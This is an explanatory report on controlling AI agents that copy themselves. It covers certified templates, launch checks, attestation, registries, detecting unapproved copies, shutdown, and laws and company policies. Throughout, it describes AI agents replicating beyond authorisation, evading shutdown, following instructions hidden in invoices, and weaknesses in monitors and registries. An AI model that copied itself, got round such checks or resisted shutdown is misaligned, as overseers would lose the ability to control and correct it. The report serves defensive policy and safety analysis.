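| Five independent templates | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five templates that share half their risk | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Every row has the same expected loss, 1% of the agents. Using five independent templates almost removes the chance that all the agents fail, but it raises the chance that at least some fail from 1% to about 4.9% (1 − 0.99^5).

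The last row is probably closer to what a company could buy. In that row, half of each template's risk comes from a cause that disables all five together, which gives a correlation of about 0.5 between any two. Hossain and colleagues measured a similar correlation among leading models, although errors on test questions may be a poor guide to rare, serious flaws. Using five templates instead of one then only halves the risk of losing everything.

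If concentrating on one design lets the certifier cut the chance of a serious flaw from 1% to 0.5%, the single template matches the five correlated ones on the risk of total failure and does better on every other measure. It also takes less work to certify, because each template needs its own tests and a new approval whenever it changes.

The right number of templates depends on what kind of loss the company fears. If it could manage for a week with four-fifths of its invoice agents but not without any, it has good reason to maintain several templates. If a single failure would be a disaster, for example because one agent can publish every supplier's bank details, each additional template adds another chance of disaster.

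Unauthorised copying is mostly a danger of the second kind. An escaped lineage with a reproduction number above 1 can keep growing whether it began with one agent or a thousand, so one bad template among five is enough to start such a lineage. This is a reason to use a few very well tested templates for agents that could copy themselves, and more variety for agents that could not. Using several templates would also reintroduce variation for selection to act on, though only among designs that the certifier has tested.

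A reasonable compromise for the invoice agent is one main template and one reserve, built on a different model and harness. The reserve could process a few invoices every day so that the company knows it works. For checking payments, an ordinary program that compares each amount with its purchase order may add more protection than a third language model. The program is much less capable, but it doesn't read instructions hidden in an invoice and is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the language models.

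### Measuring diversity

Brand names are a poor guide to whether templates will fail together, so the certifier has to measure this by giving every template the same cases and recording which cases each gets wrong. Suppose two templates each fail on 100 of 10,000 test invoices. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about one of the same invoices. If both fail on 30 of the same invoices, the correlation between their failures is about 0.29.

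The test must be large, because only failures provide information. With 300 invoices, each template would fail about three times, and whether any failures coincided would be mostly luck. The test set should also include attacks. When somebody finds a trick that works on one template, the certifier should try it on all the others, because a fraudster will do the same.

An average correlation can hide a serious weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that when a few judges in a group share a blind spot, the group's majority decisions can become less reliable while the average correlation falls, because those judges now disagree with the rest. The certifier should therefore also count how often most of the templates fail on the same case, and look at what those cases have in common.

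The amount of similarity a test finds also depends on how similar the analyst expects independent models to be. Two models may fail together only because some questions are hard for all models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the question sets that Kim and colleagues had used. Adjusting for each question's difficulty removed most of the apparent similarity, and reversed it for some pairs of models.

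They caution that this result may be unreliable because they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, but the correlation appeared once they added other companies' models. Kohli avoided this problem by estimating difficulty from how much people disagreed. On his main test, difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

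This dispute matters less for choosing templates, because if all five fail on the same invoice, the company has lost its protection whether the invoice was hard or the models were too similar. The relevant figure is the plain rate of joint failure. Adjusting for difficulty helps the company decide later whether to try a differently trained model or send such invoices to a person.

### The certifier's power

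Whoever chooses the approved templates also chooses the design of every copy and the judgements built into it. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes monoculture as a bottleneck, a point that many people must pass through to reach many different opportunities. It reports that more than 60% of the 100 largest American companies used the same résumé-screening service, as did eight of the ten largest federal agencies. That concentration arose partly because few organisations can afford to build their own system, and a rule that allowed only approved templates would add a second barrier to doing so.

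If the approved invoice agent treated handwritten invoices as suspicious, a small supplier that writes its bills by hand would wait longer for payment from every customer that uses the agent. Each customer would see only its own late payment, and finding new customers would not help the supplier if they used the same agent. The copies would also share more important traits, such as which requests they refuse, which languages they handle well and whose instructions they follow when two people disagree.

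*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* considers the objection that a shared system can make it hard for people to improve their results by honest effort, while letting anyone who learns to game it do so everywhere. With the invoice agent, an honest supplier can complain only to a certifier it has never dealt with, while a fraudster who discovers one trick can use it on every customer.

A commentary in the National Law Review suggests that regulators name the conduct that must not occur, such as an AI system escaping its permitted environment, and let companies decide how to prevent it. A certifier could do this by publishing its tests and approving every design that passes, without ranking the designs or judging them on anything else. The signed template would still fix each design exactly, but developers would choose the designs. The certifier would then influence them mainly through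 its choice of tests, which outsiders could at least read and criticise.

Several competing certifiers would spread the power further and might notice different flaws. But developers would be tempted to take a rejected design to the least strict certifier. A certifier that has approved only one template for an essential job may also hesitate to withdraw it when somebody finds a flaw, because every company that depends on it would have to stop work.

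## Checking copies at launch and finding unapproved ones

An approved template restricts copying only if something compares each new copy with it before the copy starts work. The agent requesting the copy should not make that comparison. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can write code could use that ability to bypass its own safeguards, and that nobody can audit or update those safeguards separately from the agent. The comparison belongs in a launch service, a separate program that agents can send requests to but cannot change. Most of the checks such a service would make already exist in some form, but no product appears to combine them for copies of AI agents.

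### One launch of the invoice agent

On the last day of the month, the invoice agent has 900 unprocessed bills and requests a copy. The request specifies the template, the office the copy will serve and a budget of 400 model calls. The agent signs the request digitally so that the launch service can identify the agent. The company can refuse at this point, for example by switching off all launches over a holiday. If the company has no launch service and lets the agent start programs directly, it has no request to refuse, and none of the later checks happen.

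The service looks up the template in the certifier's list of current approvals. The certifier can refuse a launch by withdrawing the approval or letting it expire. If the service cannot reach the list, it must either start nothing or rely on its last saved version, which may include a template the certifier has since withdrawn. Bills can wait a few hours, so this service should start nothing. Relying on the saved version might be justified for an agent that keeps a hospital's records available.

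Next, the service checks the certifier's signature on the template, hashes the copy's files and compares the hashes with the manifest. When the company rents its model, the developer has to confirm which version it is supplying, and can refuse to supply any other. Some developers later reassign a model's name to a newer model. A company that relies on such a name cannot tell whether the copy uses the model that the certifier tested.

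The template allows four copies and three are already running, so the service reserves the last place and deducts the 400 calls from the parent's budget. The cloud provider can also set a limit, as a backup in case the company's counter is wrong. Without a shared counter, each launch can look acceptable even when the total exceeds the limit.

The service then registers the copy, recording its serial number, template, parent, machine and responsible employee. The registry should refuse any entry without a named employee. An unregistered copy may process invoices well, but it becomes a problem when somebody stops the parent without knowing that the copy exists.

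The copy also needs credentials for the mailbox, the order database and the payment system. The service prepares keys that expire after 15 minutes unless the copy renews them. The tool owners, such as the bank and the supplier of the accounting software, decide whether to accept them. Their refusal is particularly useful because it works wherever the copy is running. But a tool owner that accepts one shared password from everybody cannot tell an approved copy from any other program that uses it. Reid and colleagues therefore advise against letting agents use shared credentials or those of the person they work for.

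Before releasing the keys, the service requests attestation from the new machine, which is cryptographic evidence of the software the machine is running. If the evidence does not match the template, the service withholds the keys. If the cloud provider's machines cannot produce this evidence, the service cannot verify that the new machine loaded what it was sent.

The last step is to start the copy. The cloud provider can refuse to run it or switch it off later, but nobody outside the company can do that if the copy runs on the company's own hardware. If a launch fails after registration, the service should cancel the entry and return the budget. Otherwise, the registry fills up with entries for copies that never ran, which makes it much less useful for finding copies that shouldn't be running.

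If one administrator controls the launch service, the registry and the payment system, a single mistake or stolen password can defeat all three checks. The cloud provider and the bank add more protection than another check inside the company would, because they have their own staff and systems.

### What attestation can show

Attestation checks whether a running machine has loaded the software in a signed template. As the machine starts, a security chip or a protected part of the processor records a hash of each piece of software it loads. The launch service sends the machine a random number, and the hardware signs that number together with the recorded hashes, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old report. The service then compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

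Large cloud companies already rent out machines that can do this, including some with AI chips. Apple uses the method in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends its data only to a server that can prove it is running software Apple has published for inspection. A bank could likewise accept agents' payment drafts only from a machine that proves it is running an approved harness.

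A successful attestation shows that genuine hardware loaded particular files at a particular time but, like a signature, it does not show that the files are safe. Attestation also usually doesn't cover what the agent reads after it starts, so a copy could pass and then follow the bad note claiming that invoices from the supplier Northgate need no purchase order. If the company rents its model, attestation covers only the harness, unless the model provider's servers attest as well. Attestation of one machine also doesn't show how many other copies exist.

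The method also depends on the hardware being secure, and researchers have found flaws in several generations of these chips. Many ordinary computers cannot produce an attestation, so a missing one is not a sign of wrongdoing.

### Identifiers and registries

The serial number in the registry is only an identifier, and any program can claim it, so the copy needs a credential to prove that the number is its own. The registry adds information that other people need, such as who is responsible for the copy. Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers that distinguish individual instances. If five copies of an invoice agent are running, a log entry that names only "the invoice agent" doesn't show which one drafted a payment.

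A company's IT department can manage its agents much as it manages staff accounts, but nobody has the authority to issue identifiers that everyone accepts across companies. Reid and colleagues compare this with the web before Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites and became nearly universal. A company that hosts agents can issue identifiers to its own, but it has no incentive to do so for agents that run elsewhere. Someone who runs an agent at home has no obvious issuer.

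The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to work on the problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February draft, outlines a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project would adapt the systems that companies use to manage logins and permissions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft mostly asked for advice, and it received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments, so designers do not yet have a finished NIST standard to adopt.

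The registry also has to check the people behind the agents, because identifiers don't show how many people run a group of agents. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, an average of about 88 agents per owner. A supplier that offered every agent one free trial would give each of those owners about 88 trials on average.

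### A proposal to register every copy

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) makes a detailed proposal for such a registry, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. The registry ties each agent to an identified person or company and to machine-readable documents that state what the agent may do. A checkpoint called a legal interlock compares each significant act with those documents before the agent acts.

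The company decides beforehand whether the invoice agent may copy itself, for what purpose, how many times, and on which models and machines. When the agent requests a copy, the checkpoint applies those rules. If they permit the copy, the registry immediately records it under its parent, and the copy receives a credential with no more permissions than the parent's. The parent's checkpoint does not pass on requests from an unregistered copy, so a registered agent cannot act on its behalf.

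Other organisations have checkpoints too. Suppose a copy asks a bank for a list of recent payments. The bank's checkpoint checks the copy's credential against signed registry records, which it can store in advance so it does not need a live connection. If it finds no entry, it refuses the request. Interactions that pass through these checkpoints are called "governed", and an unregistered copy would struggle to get money, data or computing power through them. Blycha and colleagues report that some banks have begun to keep other companies' agents out of customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customer authorised. It is therefore realistic to ask banks to refuse unregistered agents.

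Copying can also overload human supervisors. Each copy can refer difficult decisions to the responsible person, so 40 copies could send 40 times as many as one would. Under the design, the company sets one limit on referrals for the whole group. If the group exceeds it, the checkpoint restricts what the copies may do, or stops further copying, until the person has caught up. No agent may approve a request from a copy it created.

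This design has not been validated empirically. Blycha and colleagues say that a simulation is running at a supercomputing facility, but they have not reported its results. They describe their statements about which failures the architecture prevents as design claims that still need a formal specification and an account of the attacks the architecture must withstand. That account would have to cover a checkpoint that forges or withholds its own records and an operator who is malicious or unavailable, and state the assumptions behind attestation. Outside tests also cannot show that a registry is publishing every record it holds.

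Blycha and colleagues expect the reduction in harm to be proportional to the share of agents in the registry. For copies that spread, a threshold seems more likely. Suppose unregistered copies would have a reproduction number *R* of 1.5 if nobody refused them, and each new copy has to obtain computing power from one supplier chosen at random. If a share *s* of suppliers refuses, the reproduction number falls to 1.5(1 − *s*). It is 1.05 when 30% refuse, so the population still grows, and 0.9 when 40% refuse, so the population dies out. The threshold is 1 − 1/*R*, or one third, the same formula that gives the share of people who must be immune to stop a disease. If each copy can approach three suppliers, the reproduction number becomes 1.5(1 − *s*³), and about 70% of suppliers have to refuse. A registry that covers a small part of the market may therefore do very little to stop copies from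 spreading, even if it works well for everyone who uses it.

### Looking for copies that never asked

These checks miss a copy that contacts neither the launch service nor a governed counterparty, so somebody has to look for it. Several organisations might notice signs of it, but each would see only part of its activity.

| Who is watching | Possible sign of a new copy | Ordinary activity that looks similar | What this party cannot see |
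|---|---|---|---|
| Computing provider | A new machine running a model around the clock | A customer starting a project | Hardware that it does not own |
| Network operator | A very large transfer, or steady traffic from an unfamiliar machine | Backups and normal model downloads | Other networks |
| Model provider | A sudden rise in one account's calls, or calls from new places | A company opening an office | Copies that run their own weights |
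| Tool owner | One credential in use on two machines, or no registry entry | An employee changing laptops | Copies that do not use the tool |

Monitoring by the computing provider is most useful for finding copies of the largest models. A common type of AI server has eight chips with a total of 640 gigabytes of memory. A model with 5 terabytes of weights would need at least eight such servers, an expensive order that the provider should notice. A model that fits on a single chip can be run without such a conspicuous order.

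The signs from accounts are more informative if the company compares them with its own records. Suppose the registry lists five invoice agents with a shared budget of 2,000 calls a day. If the cloud provider bills the company for six machines, or the model provider reports 5,000 calls, something unregistered is running. This check needs no artificial intelligence and little guesswork. It works only for copies that use the company's own accounts, but those probably include most accidental copies.

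Reports from other agents are a weaker way of finding unapproved copies. Blycha and colleagues propose letting a company require its registered agents to report any unregistered agent they meet. But METR found no agent that alerted a person during the Hugging Face attack.

Reid and colleagues note that a platform shared by several companies can monitor how its agents interact, but no one is in a position to monitor all the agents on the open internet. They say methods for combining partial views from many organisations are at an early stage.

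### Why most alarms would be false

Unapproved launches are presumably rare, so even a very good detector is hard to use. Suppose a large provider handles a million launches a day, 10 of them unapproved, and its detector catches 99% of unapproved launches and wrongly flags 0.1% of approved ones. Each day it would flag about 1,000 approved launches along with about 10 unapproved ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
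|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved launches | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Approved launches | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

The provider gets about 1,010 alarms a day, and only about 1 in 100 is real. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the provider needs 168 hours of work a day, or 21 full-time reviewers, who would also find it hard to stay alert. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slipping known bad cases into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

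To make half the alarms real, the provider would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000 approved launches. Catching more unapproved launches would make almost no difference, since the detector already finds nearly all of them.

A second detector with the same accuracy would leave 9.8 real cases and one false alarm if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But both detectors are likely to wrongly flag an unusual approved launch. If the second also flags 20% of the first one's false alarms, about 200 of them remain.

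The registry could help more. Suppose all but 2,000 of the million launches match a valid entry, and the rest are the 10 unapproved launches and 1,990 clerical errors. If the provider runs its detector only on those 2,000, it gets about 10 real cases and 2 false alarms. This is optimistic, because launches with clerical errors may look odd in other ways too. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of them, there would be about 100 false alarms, still a tenth of the original number. Both estimates assume that no unapproved copy has a valid entry.

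The provider can pause every flagged launch automatically and have somebody review it afterwards. For the invoice agent, an occasional delay of an hour would hardly matter. Deleting flagged copies automatically would be reckless when 99 in 100 are legitimate, and it would also destroy the evidence about the others.

### Withdrawing an approval

The certifier finds that the approved invoice agent drafts a payment for any bill that contains a certain phrase. The certifier withdraws the template, but the five running agents still have their keys.

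The certifier can send a notice to every launch service and tool owner. A notice takes seconds to arrive, but some who need it may be offline or missing from the certifier's list. Tool owners could instead check with the registry before allowing each action. Their information would then be current, but a fault at the registry would halt all the agents, and the registry's operator would learn a great deal about each company's business.

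Approvals expire by default unless somebody renews them. The agents' keys last 15 minutes, and the launch service issues new ones only if the template is still valid, the parent is still running and some budget remains. When the certifier withdraws the template, renewals stop, so even a tool owner that received no notice stops accepting the agents within 15 minutes. In the architecture by Blycha and colleagues, a credential's lifetime also limits how long anyone can rely on it after it is withdrawn.

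A shorter key lifetime limits the damage but makes the agents more dependent on the launch service. Five agents with 15-minute keys need only 480 renewals a day. A fleet of 100,000 needs 9.6 million, or about 111 a second, and a fault in the service lasting more than 15 minutes stops the entire fleet. Keys that last a day would survive most faults, but they would let a withdrawn agent continue for up to a day, far longer than the agents tested by Air and colleagues needed to copy themselves to another machine. Reid and colleagues add that frequent expiry works poorly for long-running agents. Designers can reduce that problem by automating renewal, so that a month-long job uses thousands of short-lived keys and repeats the checks at each renewal.

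An agent without valid keys has lost its authority, but it may still be running with supplier data in its memory. Blycha and colleagues propose recording when the authority ends and when the program stops, so that the company can measure the gap. They also describe OpenShell, software from the chip maker Nvidia that runs each agent in a sandbox. If the company deletes the sandbox, a suspended agent inside it cannot resume. Nvidia says a related hardware design, which monitors agents from outside the computer they run on, can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its sandbox.

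The company should block new launches before it stops the running agents. Otherwise, a maintenance agent that restarts stopped invoice agents would undo the shutdown. Reid and colleagues recommend that a parent pass a shutdown signal on to its helpers, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal fails. The launch service should also send the signal, using the registry's record of parents and copies, because a crashed parent cannot pass it on.

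Blycha and colleagues advise organisations to rehearse all this for each kind of agent. The company might withdraw a test template and time how long it takes for every tool to reject the copies and for the last copy to stop. A rehearsal may also reveal, before a real incident, that the registry lists five agents but staff can find only four.

### Shutting down a dispersed population

A company can withdraw keys and delete sandboxes only for copies on systems it can reach. Reid and colleagues use the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, forming a population that nobody authorised. They say no party could enforce a shutdown on the open internet. Companies might try to act together, but they have no forum for agreeing to do so, and it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it halted services that others depend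 on.

Copies can pose a risk even if some are unreliable. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes experiments on an isolated network in which single agents often failed to take over a machine. The group was much more resilient because no single machine was essential and the remaining copies could keep trying difficult targets.

In 2024, METR analysed rogue replication, a scenario in which a model escapes its developer's control and its copies avoid shutdown while earning or stealing money to pay for computing power. METR doubted that authorities could root out copies scattered across many concealed sites. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR's work, goes further, claiming that shutting down servers and monitoring calls to models become ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably. That seems too sweeping, because a provider can still cut off copies that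 rent its model, and even copies with their own weights need machines that somebody owns.

The closest practical experience comes from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a large botnet, and used them to send the infected machines a program that removed it. New versions of Emotet appeared that November. AI copies that run on a provider's model have a comparable central point of control, the provider, but copies that run on their own weights may have none.

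Whoever removes an unapproved copy also has to fix the weakness that let it in. Mirai, malware that infected cameras and routers in 2016, was removed by restarting the device, but if the owner kept the factory password, other infected machines could take the device over again within minutes.

A persistent effort can achieve more than a single large operation. Suppose investigators remove 99% of 10,000 unapproved copies in one day and then stop looking. If the remaining 100 grow by 10% a day, there are 10,000 again after about 48 days. Suppose instead that investigators remove 60% of the copies every day and each survivor makes one more, which gives the reproduction number of 0.8 from the earlier example. The expected number of copies falls below one after 42 days. If they remove only 50% a day, the expected number stays at 10,000.

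Nobody knows which of these rates is realistic for AI agents, because no such population has been available to study. Agents could be easier to contain than botnets, because a capable model is much larger than a typical botnet program and has fewer places to run. They could also be harder to contain, because an agent may adapt to attempts to remove it, while a botnet program follows the instructions it was written with.

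### Openly released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, many of these controls no longer apply. The developer cannot recall the files, and an agent can use the model without going through a model provider. A certifier can withdraw a template that uses the weights, but this does not affect anyone who runs them without a template. Blycha and colleagues concede that nothing in their architecture prevents such a model from copying itself onto hardware outside the registered economy.

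Publishing a model's weights also removes a useful piece of evidence. If an investigator finds a developer's secret weights on a stranger's server, the matching hashes are enough to show that something has gone wrong. When the weights are public, a match is no evidence of a problem, since thousands of customers may be running them legitimately. The investigator then has to judge what the copy is doing and whether anyone is responsible for it, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

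Several controls remain. A company that uses a published model can apply every launch check to its own copies, and may be better placed to do so than a company that rents a model, because it has the weights and can hash them. Computing providers can ask who is renting a large group of AI chips and stop a customer's machines when there is evidence of misuse. Banks, shops and other tool owners can refuse agents without a credential, whichever model they use. Computer owners can fix known weaknesses.

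How well these controls work depends heavily on the model's size. If the model needs a rack of expensive chips, a limited number of companies can watch for it. Air and colleagues warn that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to cheap, widely available hardware, where containment is much harder. Anthropic's study of household devices supports this. Some devices could keep their credential in a separate chip, so a copy could not take it to another machine. But Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that this would not stop the copy from using the device's own processor.

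The developer's best chance to refuse is therefore before it publishes the weights. It can run the end-to-end replication tests described earlier and withhold the weights if the results are worrying. It should leave a wide safety margin, because others will keep building better harnesses and retraining the model for years after release.

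## What laws, bills and company policies require

No law in force in the European Union, the United States or China appears to restrict an AI agent's copying or self-modification to an approved design. The closest laws require developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the risk of losing control and to report certain accidents. Bills introduced in 2026 would regulate self-improvement much more strictly but barely address copying. The leading AI companies once treated replication as a danger that needed its own threshold, but have since shifted their thresholds to other risks.

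### Laws in force

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions self-replication only in its preamble. Recital 110 lists, among the risks of very capable models, "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. Article 55 sets the duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A developer that tests for replication, takes reasonable precautions and documents them can comply even if its customers' agents continue to launch copies. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or recall a model, but this power covers the model as a product on the market, not each running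 copy.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more specific. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. It lists self-replication and self-improvement among possible sources of "loss of control", one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and agree not to proceed with a model that fails them. They must also guard against a model copying out its own weights, and report such an event within five days. This is probably the closest thing to a rule on copying now in effect. It might not cover an agent that installs its harness on another machine and keeps using a rented model, because no weights have left the developer.

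California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, does not mention replication, but it requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Stolen or copied-out weights count as such an incident only if death or injury results. A model that copied itself to a rented server without harming anyone would not meet that part of the definition, though the developer might still have to report it if the model had deceived its monitors in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

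New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also regulates what developers disclose but doesn't limit how many copies of an agent anyone may run.

China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI deal mainly with content, training data and the registration of public services, and have no provision on agents that copy themselves. A government-backed safety framework from 2024 warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources and replicate itself, but it is non-binding guidance.

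### The bill to ban superintelligence

The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

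*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also includes any system that somebody could "easily" modify to meet the first standard. The summary does not mention replication.

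Sanders and Casar's bill to ban AI superintelligence addresses self-improvement indirectly. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. But according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, the bill uses that term only once and doesn't define it. The bill would instead prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, the first of which is the ability to automate AI research and development or greatly speed it up.

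According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, the list also includes evading shutdown commands, making unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That article does not mention self-replication either. A prosecutor could still argue that the ability to replicate "could lead to" superintelligence, and a defendant could answer that fifty copies of an invoice agent are no more intelligent than one. A criminal law should not leave that question to a trial, particularly when the penalty can be 20 years in prison.

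Reason objects that the traits listed in the bill already describe products in use, because the sponsors themselves say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The objection is strong because the bill forbids a capacity, whatever the owner does with it, and writing and testing a payroll program takes much the same ability as writing and testing a new AI model. A template rule would avoid most of this problem by regulating the act of copying or changing an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrote its own harness in a sandbox, would probably be illegal under the bill, but a template rule could permit it until one of its versions left the sandbox.

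The bill would also pause the development of systems trained with at least 10^25 calculations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, The Standard reports. How this would apply to agents depends on what counts as modifying a system. An agent could go on rewriting its instructions if only changes to weights count, but even saving a note to long-term memory might be an offence if changes to any part of the agent do.

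The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) had said it was unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control. Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections of 3 November. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. The narrower bill would need a better definition than the present one has. President Trump, who could veto such a bill, said of superintelligence in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in".

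### Bills that would stop or test a model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after a serious incident.

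The text contains nothing on replication or copying. The closest provision is its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The examples include a system that alters its "operational rules or safety restrictions" without permission and one that gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

That definition may not cover an agent that copies itself only to do its job. In the experiment described earlier, some agents that had to keep a service available filled a cluster with copies, but they were pursuing the goal the researchers had set. The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face in July began in a test of hacking skill. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that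 this environment was no longer controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the company could argue that the exclusion still applies.

Where the bill applies, it would be quite useful against copies that rent a model but could do little about weights already running on a stranger's computer. An order would also require the company to preserve the weights and records, which investigators would need. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

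The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models whose training cost more than $100 million in computing. It exempts companies that offer a model solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It presumably would not cover most of the small published models that have copied themselves in experiments.

Anthropic has been lobbying for its own AI safety bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which draws on a report by Politico. Under the bill, independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine AI companies and their models. If an evaluator found a serious enough danger, it would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the release. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a company losing control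 of a model or its agents, and threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

None of the reported terms of Anthropic's bill concerns copying itself. An agent's ability to replicate would matter only as a possible cause of the losses the bill covers. The bill's thresholds resemble California's and are much higher than those in the AI Kill Switch Act, which are met when a model's unintended act causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. However, Anthropic's bill would assess danger before release, while the AI Kill Switch Act would respond to harm that has already occurred. Anthropic's bill would also stop every other federal agency from blocking a release, so its high threshold would be the only federal one for doing so.

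The American bills that name self-replication would mostly have the government study it. Representative Brad Sherman's proposal, described in his office's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, would create a programme at NIST, the US standards agency, to develop ways of monitoring AI systems for self-replication and preventing it. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would require a report to Congress covering self-replication and possible licensing, according to CongressDocket. It would also have the government assess systems that might modify themselves to evade human control, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. These steps are modest, but they could supply some of the missing measurements needed to limit copies.

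### The British bill

The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban superintelligent systems outright. Mondaq (2026) quotes its definition, which covers a system that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition does not mention copying or self-improvement. An agent whose copies nobody could shut down might meet it, but only if the agent could seriously damage national security as a result.

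The British bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that somebody could use to build superintelligence. The American bill uses the same word for traits of a finished system. The British meaning is easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model might lead to. But restricting inputs would not stop an agent from copying itself onto computers already in use.

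The non-profit ControlAI drafted the bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private member's bills like this one very rarely become law. The government has rejected separate amendments in the House of Lords that would have let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. It argued that blocking access in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing the systems elsewhere.

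### Company thresholds

Without legal limits, the main rules on dangerous abilities have been the companies' own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each list abilities that require stronger safeguards. All three lists originally included replication.

| Company | Original threshold | Later change |
|---|---|---|
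| Anthropic | 2023: success on half of a set of tasks related to replication | October 2024: a checkpoint that prompts more testing; automated AI research becomes the threshold |
| OpenAI | 2023: surviving and replicating outside the company with minimal instruction, one of several routes to the highest risk level for autonomy | April 2025: a subject for research, without a threshold; AI self-improvement gets thresholds |
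| Google DeepMind | 2024: acquiring resources and using them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware | February 2025: no separate threshold; new ones for AI research and for reasoning that could undermine human control |

Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their rules on replication, as critics say, and so has Google DeepMind. OpenAI explained that it reserves thresholds for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse, and that replication did not yet meet all of these tests. Anthropic decided that general skill at autonomous work should lead to a closer look, but not automatically to stronger safeguards.

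A threshold for research ability makes some sense, because a model that can do the work of an AI researcher can almost certainly install a copy of itself. Such a threshold will cover the most capable models but miss small ones, such as the 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment. A threshold for hacking ability might cover an agent like that, but not one that copies itself to a server it has rented.

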